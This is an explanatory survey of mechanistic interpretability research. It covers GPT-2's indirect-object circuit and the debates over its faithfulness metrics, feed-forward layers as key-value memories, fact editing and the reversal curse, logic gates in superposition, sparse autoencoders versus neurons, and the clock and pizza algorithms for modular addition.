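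One could describe a backup head with the conditional "if the name movers are inactive, output the name," though the condition holds only because an experimenter has intervened. The mechanism behind the compensation is unknown, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

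The negative name movers copy just as reliably as the name movers, but with the sign reversed, so they reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. They may limit the loss from confident mistakes, though this too is a guess. One of them, head 10.7, normally works against "Mary", but it worked slightly in favour of "Mary" after the name movers were ablated. A head's contribution therefore depends on which other heads are working, so its behaviour in the intact model isn't enough to assign it one logical operation.

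### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for faithfulness, one of their three standards, by replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over prompts with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87 percent of the full model's. But a circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came closer, within about 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. A circuit can therefore score high on faithfulness while leaving out parts the model uses.

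The completeness test is meant to detect missing parts. If the circuit contains everything relevant, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But a greedy search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart in logit difference, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

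Minimality requires every head in the circuit to affect its output. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads whose prior removal left a circuit in which removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value. This is a low bar. Removing backup head 11.9 moved the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the name movers and negative heads had been removed.

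All these tests left the MLPs running. With every MLP after the first ablated, the logit difference drops to −1.1, making "John" the more likely name. The circuit explains how information about the names moves between positions, but not what the MLPs do with it.

### How much the scores depend on the method

The 87 percent figure depends on how the test is run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the details one at a time. Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores. When the ablation also took the circuit's token positions into account, the median score was well over 100 percent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. Scores fell when the ablation covered every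 token position, and also when activations were replaced with those from a single other prompt instead of an average.

The score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores covered as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits and so makes the ratio's denominator tiny. A circuit that matches the model only on average is weak evidence for a logical formula that begins "for every prompt", because a single exception makes such a formula false.

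Different ablations in effect test different tasks, and Miller and colleagues do not conclude that any one ablation is correct. Setting activations to zero also destroys the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test must include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Replacing activations with averages from three-name prompts preserves that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name to output.

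Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced single scores with three statistical tests. An ideal circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the prompts and worse on the other half. When the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest of the model should be statistically independent of the full model's. Removing any connection from the circuit should do more damage than removing a random connection that the experimenters had added to it. The name circuit failed all three tests. Two other circuits, which were known in advance because their models had been compiled from programs, passed all three.

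The name circuit is still far from arbitrary, since it was significantly more faithful than random circuits 90 percent the size of the whole model. Removing about 20 percent of its connections made little difference to its faithfulness, so some of them are unnecessary. The seven classes therefore describe a real part of the mechanism, although some pieces are missing.

### AND, OR and adding

The backup heads suggest that some parts of the circuit can stand in for each other, which is how the inputs of an OR gate behave. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sorted the circuit's connections by this kind of relation. They distinguish three ways in which two senders, A₁ and A₂, can affect a receiver, and illustrate them with a toy model that gives these outputs:

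```
             both    A₁ only    A₂ only    neither
AND           1         0          0          0
OR            1         1          1          0
adding       2.5        1         1.5         0
```

Ablating one connection at a time misses the OR, because the other connection keeps the output at 1. A greedy search, which leaves out each connection that tests as unimportant, finds only one of the two, and which one depends on the order of the search. If it tests A₁ first, it drops A₁, which makes A₂ essential, so it keeps A₂.

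The negative name movers show this pattern. According to the appendix of Wang and colleagues' paper, the circuit has a logit difference of about 3.10. This rises to 3.13 when head 11.10 alone is removed, 3.27 when head 10.7 alone is removed, and 4.07 when both are removed. Tested singly, each head seems to lower the logit difference only slightly, but together they lower it by almost a full point.

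Chen and colleagues told the three relations apart by patching in both directions. They labeled connections AND if they mattered only when corrupted in a clean run, OR if they mattered only when restored in a corrupted run, and adding if they mattered both ways. They checked the labels on GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same receiver. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR connection did very little. Removing two adding connections did much more damage than removing one.

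The labels fit the classes of heads well. AND connections mostly join heads with different functions. For example, a name mover needs input from both S-inhibition heads and induction heads. OR connections almost always come from heads of the same class, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. The adding connections contribute most to the output, which combines the results of all three name movers.

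There are several reasons not to read this as a logical formula for the circuit. The number of gates of each type depends on the search method. A greedy search finds the three types in nearly equal numbers, while a method that learns which connections to keep finds mostly adding gates. The sorting also assumes that the two directions of patching yield equally many connections, and if they don't, it mislabels adding connections as AND or OR. More basically, "AND" here means only that an effect on the output disappears when either connection is cut, whether or not the senders represent anything true or false.

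### Is "not the repeated name" a negation?

The evidence suggests that the S-inhibition heads, the obvious candidates for the "not" in the task's formula, lower a name's score. They do this by degrees, and each additional reason to lower the score lowers it further. Under logical negation, a name is either excluded or not, so a second reason to exclude it has no further effect.

Wang and colleagues found that these heads send two signals. The token signal steers the name movers away from the word "John", and the position signal steers them away from the place where "John" first appeared, whatever word is there. To separate the two, the researchers patched in S-inhibition outputs from altered prompts. In some, a signal pointed to the other name. In others, the token signal came from an unrelated name. The logit differences were:

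| Token signal | Position signal correct | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A sum describes these results well:

```
logit difference  ≈  2.31 p + 0.99 t
```

Here p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. Similarly, t is 1 if the token signal is correct, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is reversed. The average error is 7 percent of the normal logit difference. When the signals conflict, the model follows the position signal because it is stronger, but the token signal reduces the margin.

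Because names compete for attention, lowering the score for "John" raises the output for "Mary". Suppose a name mover scores "Mary" and the first "John" equally and ignores everything else, so that each gets half of its attention. If S-inhibition lowers the score for "John" by 2, the share for "Mary" rises to 88 percent, even though the score for "Mary" hasn't changed. The absence rules in GPT-2's first layer work similarly, by diverting attention.

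The suppression does resemble a logical operator in one way, because it applies to more than one kind of content. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and compared it with the circuit for another task. In the second task, the model reads a list containing a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then has to give the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same in both tasks. The model again detects a repeated word, this time "pencil", but here the repetition helps the mover heads find the right answer. Later heads can therefore use the repetition of a word either to select something or to rule it out.

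GPT-2 medium got only 49.6 percent of the colour questions right, because its inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7 percent with no new mistakes. When they changed only the inhibition heads, accuracy rose to 81.5 percent, and the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. So the inhibition heads can suppress colours as well as names. The negative head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. In the name task it attends to the second mention of the subject, and it has a larger direct effect on the answer than any other head.

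When both names are repeated, logically excluding repeated names should give a different result from lowering their scores. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The three-step procedure then removes both names and returns no answer. GPT-2 small still scored "Mary" above "John" on about 77 percent of these prompts, though the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the logit difference barely changed, at 3.64. The researchers ran this test on the full model and did not trace the mechanism, but they noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". If both names lose some attention and "John" loses more, "Mary" can still score higher, by a smaller margin.

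## Feed-forward layers: stored facts, neurons and logic gates

The name circuit in GPT-2 small doesn't explain what the feed-forward layers contribute, though they hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that these layers work as a memory that stores patterns, each with an output to write when the pattern occurs.

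### Neurons as conditional writes

The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum over its neurons. Leaving out constant terms, a residual stream x produces

```
output = Σᵢ ReLU(x · kᵢ) vᵢ
```

Each neuron i has two vectors of learned weights, which Geva and colleagues call its key, kᵢ, and its value, vᵢ. The dot product x · kᵢ measures how well the residual stream x matches the key. If the product is positive, the neuron adds vᵢ to the residual stream in proportion to the match; otherwise it adds nothing. These keys and values are fixed once training ends, whereas an attention head computes new ones from each text.

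In an example from the paper, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in the word "a", and its value promotes "while". The neuron resembles an if-then rule from a pattern to a word, except that a better match produces a stronger effect.

The researchers studied what keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, sampling ten neurons from each layer. Graduate students read the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most strongly and looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, a neuron's fragments often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

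The evidence for the "then" part is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the model's output matrix to find the word it promotes most, and compared that word with the one that came next in the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers they matched up to 3.5 percent of the time, still far above the 0.0004 percent expected from random guesses. Neurons also rarely act alone. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it.

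### How a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model stores a fact such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes the method as three runs. The clean run gives the normal probability of "Seattle". The corrupted run adds noise to the subject tokens, "Space Needle", which lowers that probability. The last run keeps the noise but restores one activation, at one position and layer, to its clean value.

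In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights), restoring activations in the late layers at the end of the prompt had a large effect, as expected so close to the output. Restoring them in the middle layers at the last token of the subject also had a large effect, mostly through the MLPs.

Meng and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts there. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix of one MLP as a lookup table. It takes the neuron activations at the subject's last token as the key, finds an output that would make the model name a different city, and changes the matrix just enough to return that output for that key. A good edit has to work when the prompt is reworded and not change facts about similar subjects. Meng and colleagues found that edits at the last subject token in the middle layers met both conditions best. With ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, every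 edit took effect, but the model then got nearly 90 percent of prompts about similar subjects wrong.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva and another group of colleagues worked out the remaining steps by blocking attention between chosen positions to see which information had to travel where. Early MLPs at the subject's last token add many of the subject's attributes to the residual stream. Attention carries information from the words that express the relation, such as "is in downtown", to the end of the prompt. Attention heads in later layers then pick out the attribute that fits the relation. On this account, no single neuron holds the whole fact, because the MLPs supply candidate attributes and attention selects among them.

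Also in 2023, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by Peter Hase and colleagues questioned whether tracing shows where facts are stored. They compared, fact by fact, how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit worked there, and found almost no correlation. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. Both this result and that of Meng and colleagues can be right, because the agreement Meng and colleagues reported is between averages over many facts. An edit can work at a layer that doesn't store the original fact, because every later layer reads the same residual stream and a strong enough write can override a fact stored elsewhere.

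### Facts that work in one direction

If a model stored "A is B" as a statement of identity, it should also be able to use "B is A", because identity is symmetric. Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested this in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

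The researchers found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. The invented facts avoid two problems that make this a less clean test of symmetry: a parent can have several children, and web pages mention the celebrity far more often than the parent.

The models did reverse such statements when they appeared in the prompt, so the failure concerns facts stored in the weights. The key-value account explains it well. A neuron whose key matches A and whose value promotes B contains nothing that would match B and promote A. An AND gate does not produce the contrapositive for the same reason. In 2024, Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved for simplified transformers that when training strengthens the weights from A to B, it does not automatically strengthen those from B to A.

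Later work has reduced the problem by changing the training data. In 2024, Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and with its word order reversed, keeping names intact, and the models could then answer many of the reversed questions. In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model write out what its training documents implied, including reversals, and found that adding the results to the fine-tuning data also helped. Both methods train the model on the reversed statements, so neither gives it a stored rule that identity is symmetric.

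So a stored fact is closer to a one-way lookup than to a logical statement. A model can still chain lookups, as when it goes from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

### Gates on zeros and ones

Apart from recalling facts, feed-forward neurons can compute logical connectives. If x and y are each 0 or 1, one neuron gives AND and the difference between two neurons gives OR:

```
x   y   ReLU(x+y)   ReLU(x+y−1)   difference
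                       (AND)         (OR)
0   0       0            0            0
1   0       1            0            1
0   1       1            0            1
1   1       2            1            1
```

Subtracting twice the AND neuron's output from x + y gives XOR, and 1 − x gives "not x", so a few neurons can reproduce any truth table on two inputs.

Real activations take intermediate values, and the gates then stop following classical logic. When P is 0.6, for example, the AND neuron outputs 0.2 for "P and P", which in classical logic is equivalent to P. For inputs between 0 and 1, the two formulas are the "and" and "or" of Łukasiewicz logic, a system from the 1920s that allows degrees of truth. Outside that range, the formulas can't be read this way. With x = 2 and y = 0, the AND neuron outputs 1 although only one input is present.

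Overlapping features can also cause false positives. Suppose features A and B are at right angles, and a third feature C has an overlap of 0.5 with each. If A and C are active and B is not, a readout along A gives 1.5 and a readout along B gives 0.5. These add up to 2, so the neuron for "A and B" outputs 1, the same as when only A and B are active.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use a strict definition of a represented feature. A readout must be within a small error ε of 1 whenever the feature is present, and within ε of 0 whenever it is absent. Researchers often require only that some flat boundary separates the activations with the feature from those without it. Hänni and colleagues proved that two features can each be separable in this weaker sense while their AND is not, even after a further MLP, because the gap between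 the two sets of activations can be arbitrarily small.

Under the strict definition gates compose, but errors can accumulate. If each input to an AND neuron is off by at most ε, the output can be off by 2ε. Six layers of gates could in the worst case raise an error of 0.01 to 0.64, and a reading of 0.5 might then mean either true or false. A deep logical circuit therefore needs something that pushes values back towards 0 and 1.

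### Many gates in few neurons

Computing the AND of every pair among m inputs takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons if each pair gets its own, which is 499,500 for 1,000 inputs. Hänni and colleagues found a construction in which the number of neurons grows far more slowly, provided only a few inputs are active at once. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and is active when at least two of them are. To compute "A and B", the construction averages all the neurons that receive both A and B. Other inputs will activate some of these neurons, but each neuron has a different subset, so the false signals mostly average out.

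The number of neurons then grows only as a power of log m, but this result is about very large networks. With all unstated constants set to 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, the proof's formula gives about 520 million neurons for 1,000 inputs, which is many more than one per pair. For a million inputs, it gives about 130 billion neurons for 500 billion pairs.

The inputs can also be in superposition, but this requires more neurons. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers of gates with layers that correct errors to build deep networks of width d that emulate logical circuits of width about d^1.5. They point to weak evidence for such correction in GPT-2 small, whose output hardly changes when its activations move slightly. These constructions assume that features are either present or absent and are rarely active together. The researchers say their way of looking at networks "could turn out to be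 thoroughly confused".

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that such savings have a limit. If one architecture can compute any list of m′ ANDs given the right weights, each list needs its own setting of the weights, and distinguishing the lists takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so it can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to this limit. Representing m′ features without computing anything from them takes only on the order of log m′ neurons.

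Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights also represents the AND of every pair, in the sense that a suitable readout can recover it. So a researcher who can read "P and Q" off a model's activations can't conclude from this alone that training produced a gate for it, or that anything later in the model uses the result.

### What small networks learn

Training does not always produce the designs in these proofs. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks with 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs (4,950 pairs), with three inputs active at a time. Each neuron in the trained networks read every input, rather than only a few as in the theoretical constructions. Its weights were roughly 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

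For any pair of inputs, the neurons then fall into four classes. Class A gives both inputs the positive weight, class C gives both the negative one, and B₁ and B₂ give one of each. With a constant of 0.05 added before the ReLU, and ignoring other inputs, their outputs are:

| Class | Neither input active | Only the second | Only the first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
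| B₁ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B₂ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The AND appears only in a weighted sum over all the neurons, so no single neuron is an AND gate. A different weighted sum over the same neurons would give OR or XOR. The network used this design even when it had enough neurons to give each pair of inputs its own neuron. With ten or more inputs active, it began to use cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying by 0.4.

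Other small networks have learned other designs. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports that networks with one hidden layer compute Boolean formulas by giving each feature a code of several neurons. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a disagreement about a network of 50 neurons trained to apply ReLU to 100 separate inputs. One group argued that the usual training objective leads the network to exploit a quirk of the task instead of computing in superposition. Another found that the network does compute in superposition when the objective penalizes large errors more heavily.

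### Sparse autoencoders and their limits

Whether language models work like Newgas's networks affects what researchers should study in them. If single neurons mean little, the natural alternative is a learned dictionary of features. SAEs provide one for activations, and transcoders provide one for the computation in an MLP by learning to predict its output from its input through a small number of active features. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* made an early case for such dictionaries by showing that activating a feature changes the model's behaviour in predictable ways and that similar features turn up in different models.

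However, SAEs fail to capture part of the model. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with the best SAE reconstructions of the time made a model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

The dictionaries are also unstable. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations of a Llama model, changing only the random starting weights. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only about 30 percent were shared between runs. A plausible description is also weak evidence that a feature is real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists SAEs among several methods that produce convincing explanations even of untrained, random networks.

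Features with the same description can do different things. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported on two transcoder features that were both active on the word "green" and both promoted it. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature fed into features for numerical colour codes. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue. A formula that used one predicate, Green(x), for both features would get one of these cases wrong.

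Many features may not stand for words or topics. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found that only about a quarter of the features they examined in two Gemma-2 models promote a coherent set of output tokens. That share depends on the cutoffs they chose, although a language model acting as judge largely agreed with the labels. The other features may have effects that a list of tokens would not show, such as changing what a later attention head attends to.

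SAEs have also done poorly on practical tasks. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on interpretability research, cites AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, on which they do worse than simple baselines. Their supposed advantage in producing small circuits may come from an unfair comparison. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared SAE features with the MLP's outputs, which add the neurons' contributions together. Using the neurons' activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller.

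### Goodfire's case for neurons

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field was wrong to give up on neurons. Its author, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped write *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that introduced superposition with a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads the car feature back out of that combination, although later neurons were supposed to.

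Cammarata blames the unreadable neurons in the old image model on its architecture and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions of the network covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones.

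In most recent language models, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign is a "pole". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related ones. Many apparent mixtures are jobs that grew during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

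*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with systematic tests on another Qwen model, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which components drive it and which use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that clearly dominated.

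They also had AI agents describe each neuron and tested whether the description predicted the neuron's behaviour. A judge model given the description could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but that figure comes from a comparison with random text, which is much easier to rule out than a near miss. When the researchers ablated a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, they recovered 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired, though the simulation covers only strong activations.

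Independent work supports part of this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons write as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in a Llama model activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. This is consistent with the doubts about finding a fact in one place, but suggests that its parts are still readable. In Part 2, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the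 purpose.

### Objections to the neuron results

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models are thus sparser in proportion and yet have more for a researcher to read.

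The critique also finds that Goodfire's 7.8 percent is too low for the model as a whole, because Tigges and colleagues left an expert that is active on every token untouched. When that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons, though only 12 percent are needed with a better ranking. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert.

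A small rise in average loss can also hide a large loss of ability. Bushnaq argued this about SAEs, and the argument should apply to neurons too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, including nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. An explanation that predicts something new would be most valuable in these cases.

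An older worry is that some features may be hard to see even when many neurons are readable. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* discusses an activation function that made many neurons easier to interpret, but may have done so by pushing other features into weak activations. Goodfire's ablations limit how much such features can matter on average text, but the features may still matter in rare cases.

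### Which units could serve as predicates

If learned features are the right units, a logical description of a model must take its predicates from a learned dictionary of features. Training the dictionary again would produce partly different predicates, and a larger dictionary would split some of them into finer ones. SAEs also show absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. A feature for words that begin with "s" may therefore miss some of those words, so a formula that uses it as a predicate needs a list of exceptions.

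If neurons were the predicates, every researcher would share the same vocabulary, because neurons are part of the model. Each neuron would correspond to a predicate, "active above a certain level", and a conditional, "if active, add this vector". A neuron with several modes would have a disjunction in its "if" part. For example, the "John" neuron adds its word if the text is about the password cracker or the evangelist. Researchers would still have to choose the level, which affects the predicate's meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly for sea voyages in general. A formula that needed 286,000 such predicates for one token would be exact but unreadable.

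Neither approach would work on Newgas's networks. Each neuron in these networks responds to an arbitrary three quarters of the inputs, so reading it alone reveals nothing about the ANDs it helps compute. A readout finds every AND, but it would also find OR and XOR for the same pair, and the activations don't show which of them a later layer uses.

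## Modular addition: an exact algorithm built from waves

Adding modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. Clocks do this with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out its method from the weights. The network represents numbers as waves instead of using logic gates, and the right answer is the one where the waves' peaks coincide.

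### From memorizing to generalizing

The network was trained on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

The new mechanism began forming long before accuracy on unseen pairs rose. Nanda and colleagues measured the network's performance throughout training when it was restricted to the waves that the finished algorithm uses. From about pass 1,400, the algorithm gradually replaced memorized answers on the training pairs. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, then removed the remaining memorized answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only during this cleanup. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks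 did not grok.

### Adding angles

Suppose the numbers from 0 to p − 1 sit at equal distances around a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn changes nothing, just as adding p changes nothing modulo p. The network uses several such circles. On the circle with frequency k, neighbouring numbers are k steps apart. For each circle, the algorithm is:

```
w = 2πk/p

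embed:     cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb)
combine:   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
           sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
score c:   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)
```

The logit of each candidate c is the sum of its scores over all the circles. The cosine in each score is at most 1, and it equals 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5. With k = 1, each step is 72 degrees, so 3 sits at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. The "combine" lines give

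```
cosine:   (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951)  =  −0.809
sine:     (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951)  =   0.588
```

These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, where 2 sits. The scores of the five candidates are:

| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

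One frequency is enough to pick out 2, but the second increases its lead from 0.69 to 2.5. Extra frequencies matter much more with 113 candidates. On any single circle, the closest wrong answers score 0.998 against 1 for the right one, so a little noise could put a wrong answer ahead. The trained network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

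### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embeddings of the 113 numbers, only six of the 56 possible frequencies stood out, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights from the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Reading the neurons' activations along these directions gives close approximations to cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), as the algorithm requires. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each mostly follow a single frequency.

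Ablation confirmed that the network depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70 percent. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer equal probability. Replacing the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines, which accounts for 95 percent of their variance, gave a lower loss than the network itself.

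The evidence is weaker on how the network multiplies the sines and cosines in the "combine" step, and later work has mostly studied this step.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the algorithm above the "clock" and described a second one, the "pizza". They trained networks to add modulo 59. In one, they held the attention weights constant, so attention could not multiply the two inputs. This network averaged the two points on the circle instead.

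In the example modulo 5, the midpoint between 3 (at 216 degrees) and 4 (at 288 degrees) lies in the direction of 252 degrees. Doubling 252 gives 504, which is the same angle as 144, where 2 sits. The pair 1 + 1 also has the sum 2. Its midpoint is at 72 degrees, opposite 252, and doubling 72 also gives 144. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza. The doubling requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

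The pizza algorithm has trouble with pairs of numbers on opposite sides of a circle, because their midpoint is the centre. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have this midpoint, although their sums differ. The algorithm multiplies every candidate answer's score by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, whereas in the clock algorithm the distance between a and b has no effect on the scores. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the logits and the clock formula explained 75 percent. The network got 32.8 percent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

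Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every possible input, but did not explain how its neurons do it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the doubling as numerical integration, in which a sum over many neurons approximates an integral.

Two different algorithms for such a simple task would weaken the hope of finding common mechanisms across networks. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one strategy, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders after division by 7 and 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. For example, if the first two remainders are 3 and 10, the third is 10. In logic, this is a conjunction of two conditions that only one number from 0 to 90 satisfies.

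A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors, so the network cannot use exact conditions of this kind. According to McCracken and colleagues, each frequency instead favours the numbers near the answer on its circle. Only the right answer is near the peak on every circle. They proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. The strategy resembles a conjunction, but the network adds up degrees of support instead of checking whether each condition holds.

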